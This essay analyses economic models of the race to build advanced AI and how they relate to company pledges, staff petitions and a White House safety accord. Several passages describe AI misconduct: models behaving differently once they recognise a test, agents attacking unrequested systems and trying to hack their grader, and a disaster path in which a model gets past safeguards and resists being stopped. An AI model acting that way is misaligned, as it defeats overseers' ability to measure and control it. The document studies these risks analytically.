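The results can't be applied directly to companies. The risk was private, the stakes were small, the race was short, and participants could not negotiate or make binding promises and faced no regulator. They were also individuals (44% from South Africa and 11% from Poland), not boards with legal advice. The experiment is best read as evidence that people in a race tend to copy a rival's recklessness, though the size of that tendency may differ for companies.

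### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared them with the human data. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the best predictor of a player's next choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of an Unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
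| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but, unlike people, responded little to what its rival had done. People also varied far more than any of the models. When Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, people's races covered all 11, while Claude Opus 5's covered only two. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

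Telling a model that it represented a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one also raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven. It correctly recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Showing it the arithmetic for the current round raised its share of Unsafe choices from 52% to 61%. Retelling the game as a different story moved that share between zero and about a third. The larger models may understand the game much better, but the study doesn't establish that.

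The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither pattern supports Polborn or Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

Language models are therefore poor substitutes for company boards. Researchers can still use them cheaply to find flaws in a game before people play it. They would become directly relevant if companies let AI agents make development decisions, and the wording of the agents' instructions would then be worth testing first.

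### What extra safety spending achieves

The parameter most needed to set a safety budget is the effect of safety spending on failures. A developer could measure part of this effect by giving copies of one model different amounts of safety work and having testers attack all the copies without knowing which is which.

| Safety budget | Failures, case 1 | Failures, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
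| 2 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 11% | 14% |
| 8 | 8% | 14% |

The first two rows of these invented results are not enough to distinguish the two cases. In case 1, each doubling of the budget removes a quarter of the failures, an elasticity of about 0.4. In case 2, the failure rate stops falling at 14%, which is the kind of risk Jones's φ describes, where more spending doesn't help. Testing four budgets is enough to distinguish a steady return from a floor, and could also help to choose between the curves used to divide money among layers of defence.

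Comparing companies would be much less reliable. A company with more dangerous models may spend more on safety because they are dangerous, which would make the spending look useless or even harmful. Comparing a company with itself before and after a budget increase is better, but its models change at the same time.

Incident reports can mislead. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and notices 30% of them. It then pays for better monitoring and training, which cut the incidents to 60 and raise the share it notices to 80%. Recorded incidents rise from 30 to 48, although the company has become safer. An investigator can correct for this by planting known failures and counting how many the monitoring catches.

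Even a good experiment only measures failures that testers can produce. Jones's ξ and Gan's rate of safety learning concern disasters, and a method that removes a quarter of ordinary failures might remove all the risk of disaster or none of it.

### Why measured safety can improve when actual safety doesn't

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of risky situations in real use, but never when it knows it is being tested. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers record a failure rate of 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 70% of tests, they record 3%, even though the risk to users is the same.

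OpenAI finds that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a December 2026 report on AIAIAI.FYI's news page *AI safety*. In September, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. If detection rises with capability, test scores overstate safety most for the most capable models, which matter most.

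If testers know how often the model recognises a test, they can correct the score by dividing the measured rate by the share of tests it doesn't recognise. In the example, 3% divided by 0.3 gives the true rate of 10%. But if they know only that the model recognises between 60% and 80% of tests, the true rate could be from 7.5% to 15%. The range widens quickly as recognition approaches 100%.

Scores can also improve because developers fix what the tests measure. A model trained on the failures its testers found will do better on similar tests, but it may be just as likely to fail in ways nobody thought of. Once a budget, a bonus or a regulator's approval depends on the score, the developer has a reason to move effort from untested dangers to tested ones. Keeping some tests secret and frequently replacing them reduces this problem. So does checking samples of real use, where the model is less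 likely to detect a test.

### The chance of disaster

Analysts measure ordinary risks, such as car crashes, by counting events. No AI disaster of the kind these economic models describe has happened, but that is weak evidence that the risk is low. Language-model chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. If each year had carried the same independent chance of disaster, four safe years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above 53%. The AI systems in use during those years were also much weaker than the ones the economic models describe.

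Where data is missing, surveys provide expert judgment. The best known, by Katja Grace and colleagues, polled 2,778 AI researchers and is the source of the 5% and 10% medians that Jones cites. Lashkari warns of several biases, including a tendency to avoid extreme probabilities and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. He also quotes the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who objects that people already worried about existential risk funded, phrased and analysed the survey. Another critic he quotes, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI society AAAI, thinks it concentrates on how much to worry when a careful analysis of the risks would be more useful. These objections are reasons to doubt the medians, but they don't provide a better estimate.

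Forecasters can build a track record on events that happen often, but a record can't easily show who is right about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster puts that risk at 5% over the next decade and another puts it at 10%. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the first had given that outcome a 95% chance and the second 90%, so the evidence favours the first by a ratio of only 1.06. Against a forecaster who had put the risk at 75%, the ratio would still be only 3.8.

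Breaking the disaster into steps makes it possible to test part of its estimated probability. For instance, an AI model might have to attempt something seriously harmful, get past the company's safeguards, and then defeat everyone's efforts to stop it. Researchers can stage the first two steps in controlled tests and count how often each happens, though a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Nobody can stage the third step, so the overall probability still depends partly on a guess.

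### A ranking

Researchers can now measure several parameters. The easiest is the growth of computing power, since outside estimates already exist and support Gan's assumption. Next are the rough split between research and customers, then market shares and the time rivals need to catch up. Researchers can also use games to measure how people respond to rivals, and the most useful next experiment would be a game in which one player's recklessness endangers everyone.

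**Some parameters are measurable with company data.** The effect of safety budgets on known failures deserves priority because it bears on every spending decision and a company could measure it by experimenting on its own models. The next priorities are the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use, the time spent on testing before each release, and the safety share. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators could collect much of the data.

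The value of winning a race to AGI, the effect of safety spending on disasters, and the chance of disaster cannot be measured in advance. The value of winning is the least difficult to estimate, because today's markets at least show how much a short lead is worth. For the other two, tests can expose particular dangers and rule out some optimistic guesses, but a developer will have to choose its safety budget without knowing either number.

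## How the models have entered company and government decisions

Companies and governments already have to decide how fast to develop AI and what to promise about safety without the missing numbers. Some of their documents read much like the race models, but that similarity alone is weak evidence that a model influenced anyone.

The best evidence that a model influenced a decision would be a decision document that cites it. A document that contains the model's argument without citing it is weaker evidence, because people made the same argument about arms races long before AI, and a chief executive with rivals can reach it without a model. A policy that merely matches what a model describes is weaker still, because decision-makers may have adopted it for another reason. Even a citation isn't conclusive, since officials can add one after deciding. Models can also influence decisions through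 conversations that nobody records.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

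Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled the same worry five years earlier in *Racing to the Precipice*. The charter contains the same argument but cites no model.

Their equations show why such a promise could work. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and enmity (how much a team minds a rival's success) is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up would overtake it at any higher level. If the runner-up withdraws, the leader can take every precaution, and the risk falls from 40% to zero. The runner-up's expected payoff also rises, from 0.3 to 0.5, because a rival's safe success is worth 0.5 to it.

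If enmity were 1, a rival's safe success would be worth no more to the runner-up than a disaster, so the runner-up would have no reason to withdraw. OpenAI's promise avoids this problem by covering only "value-aligned" rivals, whose success OpenAI could welcome. Its weakness is that OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and named no outside judge of whether a rival was close to AGI or careful enough to deserve help. If two companies each thought themselves the more careful, both would keep competing.

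OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) sets out a new list of principles that omits the clause. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead expects periods in which the company will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment, because companies can work together on safety and still race. He gives no reason for the omission, although he promises to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

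### Loosening safeguards after a rival does

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its rules for models that could cause severe harm. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the April 2025 version, OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The clause sets four conditions for an adjustment. OpenAI would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

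OpenAI describes the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and makes no argument about racing, so the link to the models is only a resemblance. But the condition about overall risk depends on whose system can cause the disaster, a question on which Polborn differs from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

Suppose the rival's system has a 20% risk of causing severe harm and OpenAI's has a 5% risk. If the two fail independently, the overall risk is 24%, and it rises to 32% if OpenAI loosens its safeguards until its own risk is 15%. If only the least restrained system matters, as in Polborn's model, the overall risk stays at 20%.

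Polborn's assumption is plausible for deliberate misuse, because an attacker who can already get help from the rival's model gains little from a second one. It is much less plausible for systems that escape their developers' control, because each one is a separate source of danger. OpenAI could therefore meet its own condition for some risks but not others, so a single adjustment for all of them would be a mistake.

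### From a staff petition to a speed limit

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The signers said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. This is the central claim of the race models, though the statement cites none of them.

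John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

Whether a public statement helps depends on the game's payoffs. In the RAND example with an expected harm of 20, a country should hold back if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will too, so a statement that raised its confidence from 50% to 70% would change its best choice. If the expected harm were only 5, the country would do better to accelerate however confident it was, and the statement would not change its choice without enforcement.

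In September, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, took up the petition's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and called for slower progress in capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Fudenberg and Koh's moving safety threshold is a mathematical version of the same idea.

Amodei attributes his change of mind to two developments, not to an economic model. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

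His plan separates what one company can do alone from what needs agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the access an employee would have. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate to limit the pace of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Agreements with authoritarian governments would follow if compliance could be checked. The plan is consistent with Gan's result that one lab slowing down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

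Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Under these limits, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally.

As a rough guide, Gan's fitted rate of safety learning implies that two weeks would remove about 4% of the hazard at every later level of capability, and 60 to 90 days would remove 16–22%, not counting any danger during the wait itself. In September Amodei had argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and at Gan's rate that much time would remove 64–87% of the hazard. A single wait of two weeks to 90 days would remove much less, though waits before every new generation of models would add up.

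In the November essay, Amodei also argues that competition can make companies more careful, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Most race models leave this effect out. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so.

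In the 2013 model, this would mean that a team loses less speed by being careful, which would reduce the risk. Amodei bases his claim on his own experience, but an outsider could test it by checking whether companies adopt a practice soon after losing recruits because they lacked it. He also concedes that the effect is strongest for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

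### Supporters, sceptics and the leader's motives

Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the September essay almost immediately, according to Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed it too.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

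The models give this suspicion some support. In one of Roussel and colleagues' examples, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind it races. A leading company's call for a slowdown is therefore poor evidence that it is putting safety before profit. Support from companies that are behind is harder to explain as an attempt to preserve a lead, but they can praise an essay without giving anything up or committing to anything.

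David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the regulation itself. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, before either essay, he accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

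Sacks and Amodei could both be right. Rules that drove out smaller competitors would benefit the leading companies, but in Polborn's model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the risk is lower with one developer than with two. Neither model includes the harms of monopoly, so neither can be used to judge whether the lower risk would justify them.

### Washington's race

*Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, opens with a statement by Trump that global competitors are racing to exploit new technologies. He concludes that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

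The statement describes the gains from coming first but no harm from racing to get there. In the RAND model, if the expected harm is zero, acceleration is the best choice for any country that prefers winning to losing and can improve its chances by speeding up. The statement's position resembles that result, but it cites no model, and officials who believe a race is under way could reach the same conclusion without one.

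Legislation had largely stalled by November 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, though Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

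The result of that preference was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- internal checks on what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons
- an internal team that makes sure those checks work
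- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", though it carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

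Two of the four layers depend on managers listening to their staff. Basu notes that the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Would the accord slow the race?

Gan concludes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord would not slow labs down. In the model, a lab speeds up because arriving early improves its chance of the prize and because it bears only part of the added danger. The accord changes neither incentive, so labs still put half their computing power into capability research. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

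The accord could still lower the risk by improving safety work. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept their current pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, the faster race cancels up to about a third of the reduction in risk.

The main conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan represents the accord. If labs choose their speed freely and audits don't affect that choice, audits can't slow them down. Real audits might slow labs down, for example if a board required an auditor's approval before releasing a model and the auditor needed two months to examine it.

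Audits could also affect speed by giving companies information about their rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, firms hold back more easily when each can see what the other is doing. The labs in Gan's model choose their speed once, so they can't respond to what they learn. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may learn little from the audits. Gan's verdict is sound for the accord as signed, but a version that required publication or gave auditors power over releases would need a different model.

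Competition law may make a stronger accord difficult. The companies agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", and Gan notes that even this could raise antitrust concerns. US guidance weighs the benefits of qualifying standard-setting against its harm to competition rather than forbidding it. Gan argues that regulators could distinguish rules on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. But the model has no prices, so it can't be used to show that an exemption would be harmless to customers.

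### The citations mostly run the other way

Where a recent model and a decision are demonstrably connected, the decision usually came first:

| Event | Models that cite or draw on it |
|---|---|
| January 2026: Amodei and Hassabis say they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused | *Racing to Ruin*, July |
| August 2026: the AI Futures Project proposes government caps on risk | Gan's race model, November |
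| September 2026: Amodei's first essay on pacing | *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, later in September, and Gan's race model |
| 29 September 2026: the White House accord | Gan's race model |

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* opens with Amodei's essay and examines when companies would voluntarily follow the essay's advice. The paper suggested embedded evaluators after Amodei had already committed Anthropic to them, so the match between model and policy is not evidence that the model shaped the policy. Earlier race models may have influenced people at these companies for years, but a similar argument in a later essay can't establish that.

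Jones's work on safety budgets is a clearer case of official use. In *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, a government minister cites Jones's figure of more than 8% of GDP. The citation shows that the model reached someone in government, which a resemblance alone would not show. But the lecture isn't a decision, and no budget followed from the figure in it. RAND's report is even further from a decision, since offering advice to governments is no evidence that any of them took it.

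### How a model can mislead

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race can be dangerous even if nobody is racing. A model can add to that danger, because a reader who sees a race worked out in equations may forget that the modeller assumed it. In RAND's model, for instance, the two countries can keep to a baseline AGI programme or accelerate, but they can't decide against AGI.

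*Winning the Race* assumes that the United States and China are in a race. Rivalry between the two countries was a political theme well before RAND published the model, and the modellers probably took the premise from politics, so it would be unfair to blame the model for it. Harm is more likely to come later, if officials cite such a model as independent confirmation of what they already believed.

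Leaving out a condition is a more common fault. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a fact in its headline, but RAND's model produces one only when the expected harm is small. The article reports a growing agreement that a slowdown may be needed and that no company can risk slowing down alone. That fits a coordination game at least as well, because in such a game each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same.

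A government that believed the headline would conclude that only enforcement could work and might neglect cheaper ways of building trust, such as shared monitoring. The phrase "prisoner's dilemma" is so common that a journalist could use it without relying on a model, so the headline illustrates the error but doesn't prove that a model caused it.

Gan's paper handles the same problem better. Its abstract says of the accord that "in the model it does not slow the race", which limits the claim to the model. Shortening this to "economists find that the accord won't slow AI" would remove the condition that makes the claim true.

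The 2013 result on information is also easy to misuse. The forum commenter who welcomed *Racing to the Precipice* as a defence of MIRI's secrecy is a documented case, but a forum comment is not company policy. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected to publish less of its research in future, but it cited "safety and security concerns" and did not claim that ignorance makes races safer. The 2013 model would not support a policy of publishing less, because it isn't about publishing research.

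Finally, people can mistake a result that depends on a modeler's judgment for a finding. In the lecture, the minister presented Jones's 8% as the model's baseline result, but it is an average over ranges that Jones chose.

Gan's 75% began as an example in a blog post, and it too could come to be quoted without its caveat. Gan adds that another forecaster, Greenblatt, gave the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort, and takes a lower case of 25% from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. These figures are all judgments, so the agreement between Gan and Greenblatt doesn't make 75% a measurement. Gan labels the numbers as illustrative in a table of parameters, but press releases and speeches seldom repeat such labels.

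It would be a similar error to treat Amodei's "year or two" as confirming Gan's rate of safety learning, under which a year removes most of the later hazard. Gan fitted that rate to the AI Futures Project's guess about what a cap on risk would achieve, so the apparent agreement is between two opinions about something nobody has measured.

### In defence of the race models

Defenders of the models can fairly reply that the models describe a real problem. More than a thousand people in the industry signed a statement saying that competitive pressure keeps companies from slowing down, and the head of a leading company has asked for laws to relieve that pressure. OpenAI recognized the danger early and addressed it in its charter. If the models helped make this way of thinking familiar, they may have made joint commitments easier to propose.

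They may well have done so, but Amodei himself points to an alarming incident and a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Either would have been a reason to act without any equations. The employees' statement also starts from what AI companies were close to building. These developments explain why the calls came in 2026 better than a theory that had been available since 2013.

The stronger defence is that people can use a model to find the gap in a specific proposal. Within about two months of the accord, Gan had identified that it doesn't cover speed and estimated how much difference the omission could make. The size of that estimate is doubtful, but a legislator doesn't need it to ask why an agreement meant to control a race leaves out speed.
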